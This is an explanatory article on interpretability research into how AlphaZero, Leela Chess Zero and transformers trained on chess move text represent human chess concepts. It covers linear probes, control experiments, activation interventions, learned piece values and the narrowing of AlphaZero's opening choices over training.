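# Human chess concepts in self-play engines and in transformers trained on move text

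## Which systems are compared, and how is a concept found inside them?

A chess-playing neural network chooses a move by passing a description of the game through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called parameters, until the outputs are good. Nobody tells the network what a passed pawn or an exposed king is. Since about 2021, researchers have been looking inside such networks for the concepts that human players use. Chess suits this work because people have spent centuries naming its concepts, and programmers have written many of them into code that scores any position automatically.

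Most of this research concerns two kinds of system. Self-play engines learn from games they play against themselves, without using human games. The best known are AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart that volunteers started in 2018. Transcript-trained transformers learn only to continue written game records, mostly from human play, one symbol at a time, and never receive a board. A transformer is a network design that splits its input into units called tokens and lets each token draw on information from others through an operation called attention.

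Comparing self-play engines with transformers trained on move text helps address a doubt about where human-looking concepts in networks come from. Researchers had already found single units in image classifiers that respond to mountain tops, and traces of grammar inside language models. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, pointed out that those networks had seen only human-made data, which might fully explain such findings. AlphaZero had seen no human-made data, and for that reason *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes their study as an ideal independent test. Transformers trained on game transcripts provide a rough contrast, since they also differ from AlphaZero in their inputs, training objective, layer design and playing strength.

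### How a self-play engine learns

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network f takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

The policy p is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value v is the expected result of the game, where a loss counts −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both outputs to try out move sequences before the program chooses a move. In training, each search runs 800 simulations (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Each simulation follows a path down the tree of continuations from the current position, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a high average value. The network evaluates the position at the end of the path, and that evaluation enters the averages of the moves that led to it.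 Moves that repeatedly lead to good evaluations therefore get more visits. After the last simulation, the program turns each move's share of the visits into a probability and draws its move from the resulting distribution, π.

The search usually improves on the policy that guided it, and training exploits the gap. Suppose the policy gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 0.10, but the positions after it look good and the move collects 400 of the 800 visits. The target for that move is now 0.50, and the policy shifts toward it. Once the game is over, its result z becomes the target for the value at every position along the way. Training changes the parameters θ so as to reduce a single quantity:

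loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result, −π·log p penalises a policy that departs from the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small. The updated network plays more games, and the loop repeats. AlphaZero began with random parameters, so its first moves were random. It played 44 million games over 700,000 training steps, which took about nine hours. Silver and colleagues then matched it against Stockfish 8, the leading conventional engine of the time, over 100 games. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

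AlphaZero had no opening book, hand-set piece values or human games, but Silver and colleagues built some human knowledge into it. They supplied the rules, which the search needs to generate positions and recognise the end of a game, and matched the network's layout to the grid of the board. They also tuned the random noise that keeps the games varied to the typical number of legal moves, and scored overlong games as draws.

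AlphaZero's network receives a stack of 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid of numbers. Twelve planes encode the pieces in one position, with one plane for each of the six piece types belonging to the side to move and six more for the opponent's. Each plane has a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. Two further planes record repetitions. The stack holds these 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, 112 in total, and the remaining seven give the colour to move, castling rights, the move count and the count toward the fifty-move draw. The network is therefore given the location of every piece, always from the viewpoint of the player to move.

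McGrath and colleagues trained their own copies of AlphaZero for a million steps. The body of the network has 20 blocks of convolutions, operations that combine each square's values with those of its immediate neighbours. Each block outputs 8×8×256 = 16,384 numbers, called activations, and the researchers searched for concepts in these.

Leela (Lc0 for short) is trained in the same way as AlphaZero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) summarises the method: the policy learns from the visit counts of the search, and the value learns from the final result. Leela's architecture, however, has changed. In a convolutional network, information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1 (Lc0, *Transformer Progress*, 2024). The project therefore moved to transformers with 64 tokens, one for each square, in which a square can draw on any other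 square within a single layer. Each token starts with the piece on its square in the current position and the seven before it, along with castling, en passant, repetition and fifty-move information. So when a concept that involves distant squares appears in a late layer of AlphaZero and an early layer of Leela, the difference may be due entirely to architecture.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained Leela-style transformers on fixed collections of games from an older self-play run. Their largest network learned from 500 million games, none of which it had played itself. It still learned without human data, which is what matters here, but its training resembles ordinary imitation more than AlphaZero's self-play loop does.

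Researchers probe the network without search, and it is far weaker alone than the full engine. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's network at 1620 when it plays the move with the highest policy probability and 1853 when it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best. Their own largest network reaches 2347 and 2385 in these two modes, and Sandmann and colleagues measured 2268 for the policy of the Leela network they studied. AlphaZero can fairly be called superhuman when it uses search. McGrath and colleagues state that condition, but people can easily drop it when retelling their results.

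### Learning from the written moves

Standard chess notation gives the letter of the piece and the square it goes to, so "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. Pawns have no letter, so "e4" means that a pawn moves to e4. An "x" marks a capture, so "exd5" means that a pawn from the e-file captures on d5. The usual file format, PGN, lists these moves with their numbers. UCI notation gives the starting square and the destination, so "e4" as a first move becomes "e2e4".

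A transformer trained on move text reads a game record from left to right. After each symbol, it outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. Training does not reward winning, so when the players in the records blunder, the model is trained to predict the blunder.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks of this kind, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human games from Lichess. Each token was a single character from a vocabulary of 32. The larger network produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo. Memorization does not explain these results, because by the tenth turn each of 100 sampled games had a move sequence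 that did not appear in the training data. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, had earlier trained on at most 200,000 games, written in UCI notation with one token per square. They point out that to continue a game legally, a network has to track whose turn it is, where all the pieces are, which of them can move, and where to.

In the opening "1.e4 d5 2.exd5", White advances a pawn to e4, Black advances one to d5, and the white pawn captures it, leaving e4 empty and a white pawn on d5. AlphaZero's input contains both facts directly. It is Black's turn, so White's pawns are on the plane for the opponent's pawns, which has a 1 in the cell for d5. All twelve piece planes of the current position have a 0 in the cell for e4.

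After the moves "e4 d5 exd5", e4 is empty and a white pawn stands on d5, but neither fact appears directly in the text. The text still contains "e4", and it contains "d5" twice, first for the black pawn and then for the white pawn that captured it. A network that reads only this text has to combine the moves in order, and it must have learned from other games that a capturing pawn leaves its old square and that the captured piece is removed. In UCI notation the same moves are "e2e4 d7d5 e4d5", which shows the pawn leaving e4 but doesn't mark the capture or name any piece.

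AlphaZero receives the position of the pieces as input, so being able to read that position from its middle layers is no discovery. A transformer trained on game transcripts receives only the moves, so the same result is evidence that it computes the position. Karvonen's best probe of such a model classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Any count of "concepts found" that treats the two results as equivalent will mislead.

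UCI notation also makes it possible to test a network without a separate probing model. Toshniwal and colleagues gave their network the start of a game followed by a single starting square, and checked which destination it predicted. In one example, a white bishop stands on f1. If the network predicts g1, it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1, because a bishop cannot move there. If it predicts g2, it has probably failed to track the other piece that occupies g2. The drawback is that the prediction depends both on how well the network tracks the board and on which moves it favors.

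A third group of networks, the human-imitation models, predict the moves that people play, but their inputs differ. According to *Chessformer* (2026), ALLIE represents a position by the moves that led to it, whereas Chessformer takes the 64 squares as tokens. An imitation model that receives the board has the same kind of training data as Karvonen's networks and the same kind of input as AlphaZero. Comparing it with both can therefore help show whether a result comes from the training data or the input.

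### What counts as a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position, the network's input, and returns a number. The concept "the side to move has the bishop pair" returns 1 if that player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a whole number, such as the difference in pawns, or a score on a continuous scale.

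They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation adds up hand-written scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. The score for threats, for instance, is White's threats minus Black's, with a version for each phase of the game. They also wrote 116 functions for more specific features such as forks, pins and contested files. A computer can use each function to label hundreds of thousands of positions.

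A concept defined in code reflects human understanding only as well as the code does. Stockfish's king-safety score is a programmer's version of an idea on which grandmasters disagree, and McGrath and colleagues say that no individual grandmaster's judgement equals Stockfish's evaluation. A network could assess king safety very well in its own way and still match that score badly. This problem hardly arises for something like an open file.

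The definition also excludes player skill, which researchers have looked for in transcript-trained transformers. Skill is not a function of the position, because a beginner and a master can reach the same position and only the moves before or after it distinguish them. Karvonen calls skill a latent variable, a quantity that is reflected in the text but not written there. AlphaZero's training included no comparable range of human players to tell apart.

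### Reading a concept with a linear probe

To find out whether a concept is readable from a layer, a researcher records the activations z of that layer for many positions and fits the simplest possible predictor to them. For a concept on a continuous scale the probe is a weighted sum,

g(z) = w·z + b

and for a yes-or-no concept the same sum passes through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b that bring g(z) closest to the concept's true values. The network itself stays as it was. For the 13 possible contents of a square (empty, or one of six piece types in two colours) Karvonen used a version with 13 weighted sums, which a softmax function turns into 13 probabilities, and fitted a separate probe for each square at each layer.

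With 16,384 activations per layer and at most 100,000 training positions for each concept, a probe for AlphaZero could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. McGrath and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero, and scored every probe on positions not used to fit it. All the positions came from ChessBase, an archive of games between people, although AlphaZero's training included no human games. Using a fixed set of positions keeps the scores comparable throughout training, but the scores describe the network only on positions from human games.

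The score for a continuous concept is r-squared:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value for a position, g the probe's prediction and c̄ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always answers with the average scores 0, and a score of 0.75 means that the squared error is a quarter of what that lazy answer would give. For yes-or-no concepts McGrath and colleagues balanced the two answers, so that guessing is right half the time, and rescaled the accuracy a to 2a − 1. Guessing then scores 0 and perfection 1, and a probe that is right on 90% of positions scores 0.8. Karvonen reports plain accuracy, so the numbers from the two studies do not sit on one scale.

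A high score means little until one knows what the probe would have scored for free. Three controls deal with this.

- **Raw input.** The researcher fits the same probe to the network's input. If it does as well there, the layers have added nothing. The number of White's pawns is an example: adding up one plane gives the answer.
- **An untrained network.** Even random layers scramble the input into many new combinations, and some of them may happen to suit the probe. Karvonen's probes got about 75% of squares right on networks with random parameters, presumably because so many squares are empty or predictable. The distance between 75% and 99.6% is what training contributed. For AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues could follow the scores from the random starting network onward.
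- **Random targets.** Here each position gets a random number in place of a concept value. A probe that could predict these numbers would show that the method can fit anything, and its successes with real concepts would be worthless.

A concept is by definition a function of the input, so the raw input already contains all the information needed to compute it. Layers cannot add information, but they can make it easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image and its encrypted copy, which contains the same information but is of no use to a viewer. If the probe score rises above the raw-input control, the network has put the concept into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept itself, and its score would then reflect the probe's ability rather than the network's representation.

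A simple probe can miss a concept that the network represents. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which AlphaZero marks a capturable queen by a positive activation on whatever square the queen occupies. The activations contain all the information, but a probe with few non-zero weights will cover only the squares where queens are most often capturable and miss the rest. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, and McGrath and colleagues see no particular value of r² at which a concept starts to count as present.

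### Is the concept used?

Even a perfect probe score does not show that the network uses the concept to choose its move. The probe may be detecting something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, a probe for king safety would do quite well on a network that represented only open lines near the king. Testing on new positions would not reveal the difference, because the two are correlated there too. The information may also be left over from an earlier step and no longer used. McGrath and colleagues state that their probing establishes correlation and not causation "in any forms".

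An intervention goes further. The researcher changes the activations in the middle of a run and checks whether the output changes in the way the supposed concept predicts. Karvonen did this by addition:

x′ = x + αp

where x is the vector of activations, p the direction that the probe associates with some content (a white pawn on c2, say) and α a number that sets the strength and sign of the push. Subtracting the pawn's direction ought to erase the pawn from the network's internal board while the text of the game stays the same. If the network really consults that board, its next moves should be legal in a position without the pawn, and it should stop trying to move the pawn. The share of moves that were legal on the altered board rose from about 41% to 92% in the larger network. A probe alone could not have shown this.

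Sandmann and colleagues describe two other forms of intervention, which Jenner and colleagues applied to Leela in 2024. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, for instance with a piece added or removed. The researcher then copies the activations of a single square from the altered run into the real one and measures how far the odds of the correct move fall. In ablation, the researcher sets a component to zero, such as the single attention link that carries information from one square to another, and takes the same measurement.

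Intervening on the activations can put the network into a state that no real game produces, and its behaviour there may be uninformative. When Karvonen erased one pawn from the network's internal board, the other pawns became fainter too. Changing the position instead of the activations doesn't reliably isolate a concept, because chess concepts depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king, which cannot be moved to safety without putting the king in check. Even when a concept has a causal role, it may not determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which Leela's middle layers contain the right solution, and this solution measurably influences the output, but the network still plays a different move.

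The evidence for AlphaZero therefore covers many concepts but comes mostly from probes, while the evidence for transcript-trained transformers covers few concepts but includes supporting interventions. The evidence for Leela falls somewhere between, and some of the work on it doesn't start from predefined concepts. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) first break Leela's computation into sparse components, then interpret them and test their effects. A probe can find only the concepts researchers look for, so a concept missing from the right-hand column of the table's last row may simply not have been tested.

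| | Self-play engines | Transcript-trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of games | The program's own games, or those of an earlier self-play run | Mostly human games, such as 16 million from Lichess |
| Input | The board, with the seven positions before it and the state of special rules | The text of the moves |
| Objective | Match the visit shares of the search and forecast the result | Predict the next symbol |
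| Architecture | Convolutions in AlphaZero; a transformer with one token per square in recent Leela networks | A GPT-style transformer that reads from left to right |
| Playing strength | Superhuman with search; the network alone rates 1620 to 1853 (AlphaZero) or about 2270 (the Leela network of Sandmann and colleagues) | Karvonen's larger network wins 64% of games against an opponent of roughly 1300 |
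| Concepts probed | Material, mobility, king safety, threats, pawn structure and many more in AlphaZero; future moves and tactical ideas in Leela | Chiefly board state, along with the skill of the players |

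## Which human concepts does AlphaZero represent, and where and when do they appear?

McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, published their study of AlphaZero as a preprint in 2021 and a revised version in *PNAS* in 2022. They used probes to test for each human concept at every depth of the network and at many points in its training. The probes detected many of the concepts, mostly in the first half of the network and after only about 3% of training. They could not detect several concepts about pawns, and a few other concepts became harder to detect as AlphaZero got stronger.

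### How the researchers mapped a concept

The positions came from 100,000 games that the researchers drew at random from ChessBase. After removing duplicates, they sampled 100,000 positions to train the probe for each continuous concept, 30,000 to validate it and another 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they needed equal numbers of positions with each answer, and some patterns are rare, so the smallest of these training sets had 50,363 positions.

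Fitting a probe g to a concept c at depth d means finding the weights w that minimise

Σ (g(z_d) − c)² + λ|w|

where z_d stands for the activations after block d and |w| for the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. The first term is the probe's squared error. The second term makes the probe sparse. Each unit of weight adds the same amount λ to the total, however small the weight already is, so a weight that barely improves the fit ends up at exactly zero.

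Stockfish 8 supplied the broad concepts, such as threats and king safety. The researchers also wrote their own functions, which test, for example, whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to its king.

For each concept, the researchers fitted a new probe at every depth, from the raw input through all 20 blocks, and repeated this for networks saved at many points in the million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores against depth and training step, and called the result a what-when-where plot. It shows when in training and where in the network a probe can read the concept. Each plot includes two of the usual controls, the raw input (depth 0) and an untrained network (step 0). Probes for random targets scored zero at every depth and training step.

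Each training step used 4,096 positions, so a network at step 32,000 had processed about 131 million. Every 1,000 steps, the newest network took over playing the self-play games, so the training data changed along with the network.

### Most concepts appear after about 32,000 steps

For many concepts, probe scores stay low at every depth until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise steeply with depth over the first blocks and level off, typically after block 10. Scores for king safety, mobility and threats all increase sharply at around 32,000 steps. Scores are low at depth 0 (the input) and at step 0 (the untrained network), so neither the input nor a random transformation of it can account for the probes' later success.

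Stockfish's total score, the sum of all its hand-written terms, is among the concepts that probes predict most accurately from AlphaZero's activations. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps onward. In the fully trained network, r² peaks at block 10.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because the total score consists largely of material. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, measured how much each term contributes to the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 14.1. They used Shapley values, which average a term's contribution over all possible combinations with the others. Material accounts for about 57% of the variation, king safety for 9%, mobility for less than 4% and threats for about 1%. These shares would be somewhat different for Stockfish 8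 on positions from human games, but material would presumably still dominate. A probe could therefore predict the total score quite well from little besides material, which even a probe on the raw input can count. The separate results for king safety and mobility are better evidence that AlphaZero represents subtler concepts.

One of the custom concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. To work this out from first principles, a player has to consider each of the opponent's moves and check whether the king could escape. The probe's score for this concept keeps rising through the whole network, while the scores for most others level off halfway. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. The activations contain information about the possible results of the next move, but this does not establish that the network works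 through possible moves. It could also have learned typical mating patterns, such as a king stuck behind its own pawns with a rook about to reach the back rank. A probe score cannot settle whether the network looks ahead, and later studies of Leela have used interventions to examine this.

The depth at which a concept appears depends partly on AlphaZero's architecture. Each block contains two convolutions, so information moves at most two squares per block and needs about four blocks to cross the board from corner to corner. If a bishop on a1 pins a piece to a king on h8, the first block cannot combine information from both corners at any square, though a square near the centre can do so soon afterwards. Some of the steep climb over the early blocks probably reflects this limit, which Leela's transformer does not have.

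The levelling-off after block 10 leaves the second half of the network largely unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select the move or compute features that are not in their set of concepts. They also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no list of concepts and breaks the activations into a limited number of components that add together without cancelling. Some components corresponded to things a chess player would recognise, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. The evidence that AlphaZero represents human concepts is therefore much stronger for the first half of the network than for the second.

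Like the mate threat, the bishop pair is an exception to the early levelling-off. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* notes in its account of the plots that the bishop pair is clearest in the middle to late layers, and only very late in training.

### Some concepts never appear, and others fade

The probes could not detect several pawn concepts. This is surprising at first, because pawn structure is central to how people judge a position and AlphaZero's input marks every pawn.

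The probe may be one reason. A weakness in the pawn structure can arise on any file, and a sparse probe may miss it if the network represents it on the squares concerned, as in the hypothetical case of the capturable queen. It is also possible that AlphaZero does not use these concepts, or that it evaluates pawns differently from the functions in the test. The probe scores alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

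Results for another engine are some evidence against the idea that strong networks ignore such things. Since version 12, Stockfish has had a small neural network, NNUE, as an alternative to its hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a linear model that predicts this network's output from simple features of the position. Other things being equal, the network rates a position higher when the opponent has doubled pawns (two pawns on the same file). This result is about a different network's output, so it gives no direct information about AlphaZero's layers.

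By contrast, probes recover threats and imbalance best from AlphaZero's early layers and less well from later ones. As AlphaZero gets stronger during training, probes predict Stockfish's threats score more accurately at first, then less accurately.

The layout of the network makes this fading more interesting than it might seem. Each block adds its own output to what it received:

z_(d+1) = z_d + f_d(z_d)

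where f_d is the computation of the block. If a block contributed nothing, all the earlier information would pass through unchanged. So when a probe can read a concept after block 5 but not after block 20, the blocks in between must have cancelled the information, covered it with other signals or rearranged it so that a weighted sum no longer picks it up.

Imbalance is Stockfish's term for particular combinations of pieces, most notably a bonus for the bishop pair. A probe can read it in early layers but not in the last block. The part of the network that produces the value comes directly after that block. It only mixes the activations on each square, sets negative results to zero, and takes a weighted sum of what is left, so it has little room to reconstruct a concept that is no longer readable in the last block. McGrath and colleagues therefore consider the result consistent with imbalance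 playing no direct role in AlphaZero's evaluation.

When a concept becomes harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers, that is only weak evidence that the network has stopped using it. Stockfish's material score, for example, becomes less predictable from these layers after about 100,000 training steps, but material remains strongly related to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. The network may have replaced a simple count with something more refined, such as the value of each piece on its current square. The same could be true of threats. AlphaZero may also still use the bishop pair, which Stockfish's imbalance score rewards, even though that score can't be read from the last block. The bishop pair is clearest in the middle to late layers, and Stockfish's formula may combine the pieces in a way that AlphaZero does not.

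*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The transformer reads the position as a line of text that lists the contents of the squares. The study probed it for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the centre. Probe accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. The concepts came from 1,500 positions that experts had chosen and labelled, so Stockfish's formulas cannot explain the decline in this network. The result also shows that concepts can fade in a network that uses neither convolutions nor self-play.

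The decline in probe scores could result from ordinary move selection, though Lomasov and colleagues interpret it as a drift toward "alien" representations. The last layers of a chess network have to turn an assessment of the position into a choice of move, and once that is under way, a general label such as "control of the centre" may no longer be of much use. McGrath and colleagues offer this as one of two explanations for the plateau in AlphaZero.

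### The positions that the probe gets most wrong

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. We could learn little from the remaining errors if they were random. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score, taken after block 10 of the fully trained network. These were the positions above the 99.95th percentile of error, about 15 of the 30,000 in the test set. In the preprint, they add that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, so they had not searched for a striking case.

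In 12 of the positions, the probe's score was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. The journal version specifies that the capture is a recapture during an exchange.

Suppose, for example, that Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can recapture on the next move. White is a queen behind, so a function that adds up the pieces on the board gives Black a large advantage, but the recapture will make the material level again. Stockfish's hand-written score doesn't account for the recapture because it describes the position as it stands, whereas the probe's prediction is much closer to the score for the position after the recapture.

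McGrath and colleagues hypothesize that this comes from how the two engines search. Stockfish extends its search during an exchange and evaluates the position once the captures are over, so its evaluation function is never applied to a half-finished exchange. AlphaZero's simulations do not extend in this way. A simulation may stop between the two captures, and the network must then produce a sensible value by itself.

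Other evidence suggests that a network doesn't need such a search to acquire this ability. Stockfish's search does resolve exchanges, yet Pálsson and Björnsson found that its neural network also detects forks, mating attacks and coming pawn promotions without looking ahead. Stockfish's network learned these tactics without learning a policy, so they use the finding to question a related explanation, which they attribute to the preprint, that AlphaZero picks up tactics because it learns a policy and a value together.

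Whatever their cause, the outliers suggest that the activations the probe draws on carry a value that already takes the pending capture into account, even though the researchers fitted the probe to Stockfish's total score. In most positions the two quantities are close, and the probe appears to be reading Stockfish's score. When a queen is about to be captured, they differ, and the probe's output follows AlphaZero's evaluation. The probe's largest errors in White's favour are thus cases in which AlphaZero has the better assessment, yet they lower the r². A score below 1 can mean that the network lacks part of a concept, or that it contains something better than the formula used to test it. Finding out which requires looking at the positions, and the researchers did this for only one probe.

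### From concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation

Probing tests whether a concept is present in the layers. To see how human concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues ignored the layers and tried to predict the value output v from the concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for a position, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of AlphaZero's value. The researchers fitted the weights to 100,000 positions, separately for each saved network.

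In the first version, c contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the fitted weight is 0.2 for a pawn and 1.8 for a queen, a player one pawn ahead gets a predicted value of tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20, and a player one queen ahead gets tanh(1.8) ≈ 0.95. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives the familiar kind of piece value, here nine pawns for the queen.

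Chess books usually give a knight or bishop three points, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero's implied piece values, averaged over three training runs with different random starts, had converged toward these values after 128,000 steps. The choice of error measure affects such results a little. The researchers minimised the absolute error because, as Pálsson and Björnsson report, the squared error had systematically given piece weights that were too low. When Pálsson and Björnsson tried both measures on Stockfish's two evaluations, the values stayed close to those in the books.

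The agreement on piece values is among the clearest results of the study, since nobody had supplied AlphaZero with them. It may also be one of the least surprising, because the value of a rook summarises how much a rook improves the chance of winning, which depends mainly on the rules of chess. Any learner that forecasts results well should arrive at similar values, whether or not its games come from people. The same may not be true of concepts like king safety, which can be scored in more than one sensible way under the rules.

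The second version replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation, so that its weight measures the effect of a typical difference in that concept. In the untrained network, none of the weights differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space were the first to become significant, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant after 8,000 steps but grew substantially only from 32,000 steps on, when the probes' scores for these concepts also rose sharply. Imbalance received a small weight at 32,000 steps, but it quickly fell back to about zero.

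Probes detect king safety in AlphaZero's activations at about the stage of training when its value output begins to vary with king safety. Probing and value regression are separate methods, so their agreement is some evidence that the timing is right. Kramnik had also noticed the change from the games alone, before he saw these results. He thought AlphaZero understood material early and later became better at judging when an attack on the king would succeed.

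The early weight on space, roughly the number of secure squares a player has in the centre, is harder to interpret. Pálsson and Björnsson found that space was the least important of the broad concepts they compared in Stockfish's neural network. At 2,000 steps AlphaZero was still playing the opening almost at random, so a relation between space and value at that stage may have little to do with what players mean by a space advantage.

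A weight in this regression shows how AlphaZero's value varies with a concept across positions, but not how the network computes that value. When two concepts tend to occur together, the way the regression divides the weight between them can be somewhat arbitrary. Such a model may also leave out a lot, since a linear combination of the classical concepts explained less than half of the variation in the output of Stockfish's network.

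### Objections and replies

Chess concepts overlap, so a probe may succeed by detecting a concept related to the intended one. McGrath and colleagues can partly answer this objection with their plots. The positions and concept values are the same at every layer and training step, so any rise in the score must come from a change in the network's representations. A rise therefore shows that the network has learned something relevant, but not which of several related concepts it has learned. The queen captures show that a difference can remain even when the match is close in most positions.

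The penalty that keeps the probes sparse could also make them miss concepts the network does represent. McGrath and colleagues set its strength by cross-validation, choosing the λ that worked best on positions held back from the fitting. They also interpret the scores modestly, using a measure called predictive V-information, which is how much an observer with limited computing ability can learn about one thing from another. For an observer restricted to weighted sums, it is proportional to r². A rising score therefore means that such an observer can learn more about the concept from the network, though a less restricted observer might find information that this one misses.

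It is uncertain how much accuracy a probe loses by being sparse. On standard chess positions, Lomasov and colleagues' sparse probes were more accurate than ordinary logistic regression or a small neural network for all six of their concepts. But they had only 1,500 positions, and a flexible probe easily overfits with so few examples. The AlphaZero probes were trained on far more data, so a less restricted probe might have been more accurate there, perhaps also on the pawn concepts.

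Another objection to using Stockfish 8 as the standard is that its formulas are one group of programmers' version of human chess knowledge, and later programmers changed them. McGrath and colleagues chose this version so that readers could relate the results to *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan about AlphaZero's style of play. Their custom concepts also reduce the dependence on Stockfish, because the rules of chess determine some of them, such as whether a player is in check.

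The objection is strong for the broader concepts, and king safety is the best example. Stockfish's hand-written version covers weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the attacking potential of enemy pieces. Yet it contributes only 0.019 to explaining the output of Stockfish's neural network, compared with 0.086 for the hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson then inspected positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The hand-written evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, while the network's assessment was more realistic. They conclude that the network has learned a different and better way to assess king safety. A researcher who looked only at the match with the old formula would have concluded nearly the opposite. The same may apply to AlphaZero wherever a Stockfish concept fits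 poorly or fades.

None of the results so far shows that AlphaZero uses a concept when it chooses a move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this. They explain that they did not attempt a causal analysis because the methods they considered require the researcher to assume a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, and a wrong graph would misdescribe how the network works. That is a fair reason to avoid those methods, but a less convincing reason to avoid interventions altogether, since a researcher can change activations and observe the output without such a graph.

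Behavioural tests can partly check whether a network uses a concept that a probe can read. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Alongside their probes, they constructed positions in which AlphaZero wins if it plays the moves that a concept calls for and loses otherwise. If it fails, it cannot use the concept, even if a probe can read it. Success is weaker evidence, because the network might find the winning moves for another reason, and Lovering and colleagues describe it as necessary but insufficient for having the concept.

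Stronger evidence comes from Leela. Sandmann and colleagues found that its late layers increasingly favour safe play over aggression. When they pushed the activations in the opposite direction, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions had appeared in its middle layers but not in its final choice. Leela also learned by self-play, but it is a transformer, so safety may not play the same causal role in AlphaZero, which is a convolutional network. Outside researchers cannot easily run the same test on AlphaZero because McGrath and colleagues did not release its code, parameters or recorded activations, and said that sharing them was technically infeasible.

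## Did AlphaZero learn chess in the order that people did?

McGrath and colleagues asked whether there is a single "natural" way to acquire chess concepts, and they mainly studied openings to find out. Every game starts from the same position, so the first moves in centuries of recorded games are easy to compare with the probabilities that AlphaZero's policy gives at each stage of training. Opening choices are only indirect evidence about concepts, though, because a player who switches to another first move may have a new view of space or king safety, or may just be following fashion.

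The answer depends on whether "the order that people did" refers to the history of chess or to the development of a single player.

### AlphaZero narrows its first moves, while recorded human play widens

White has 20 legal first moves. Entropy measures how evenly a player spreads their choices over them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of move i. A player who always opens the same way has an entropy of 0 bits, and one who picks among all 20 moves at random has log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. If 94% of games began with 1.e4 and the rest with one other move, the entropy would be about 0.33 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely moves that would produce the same entropy.

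| | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

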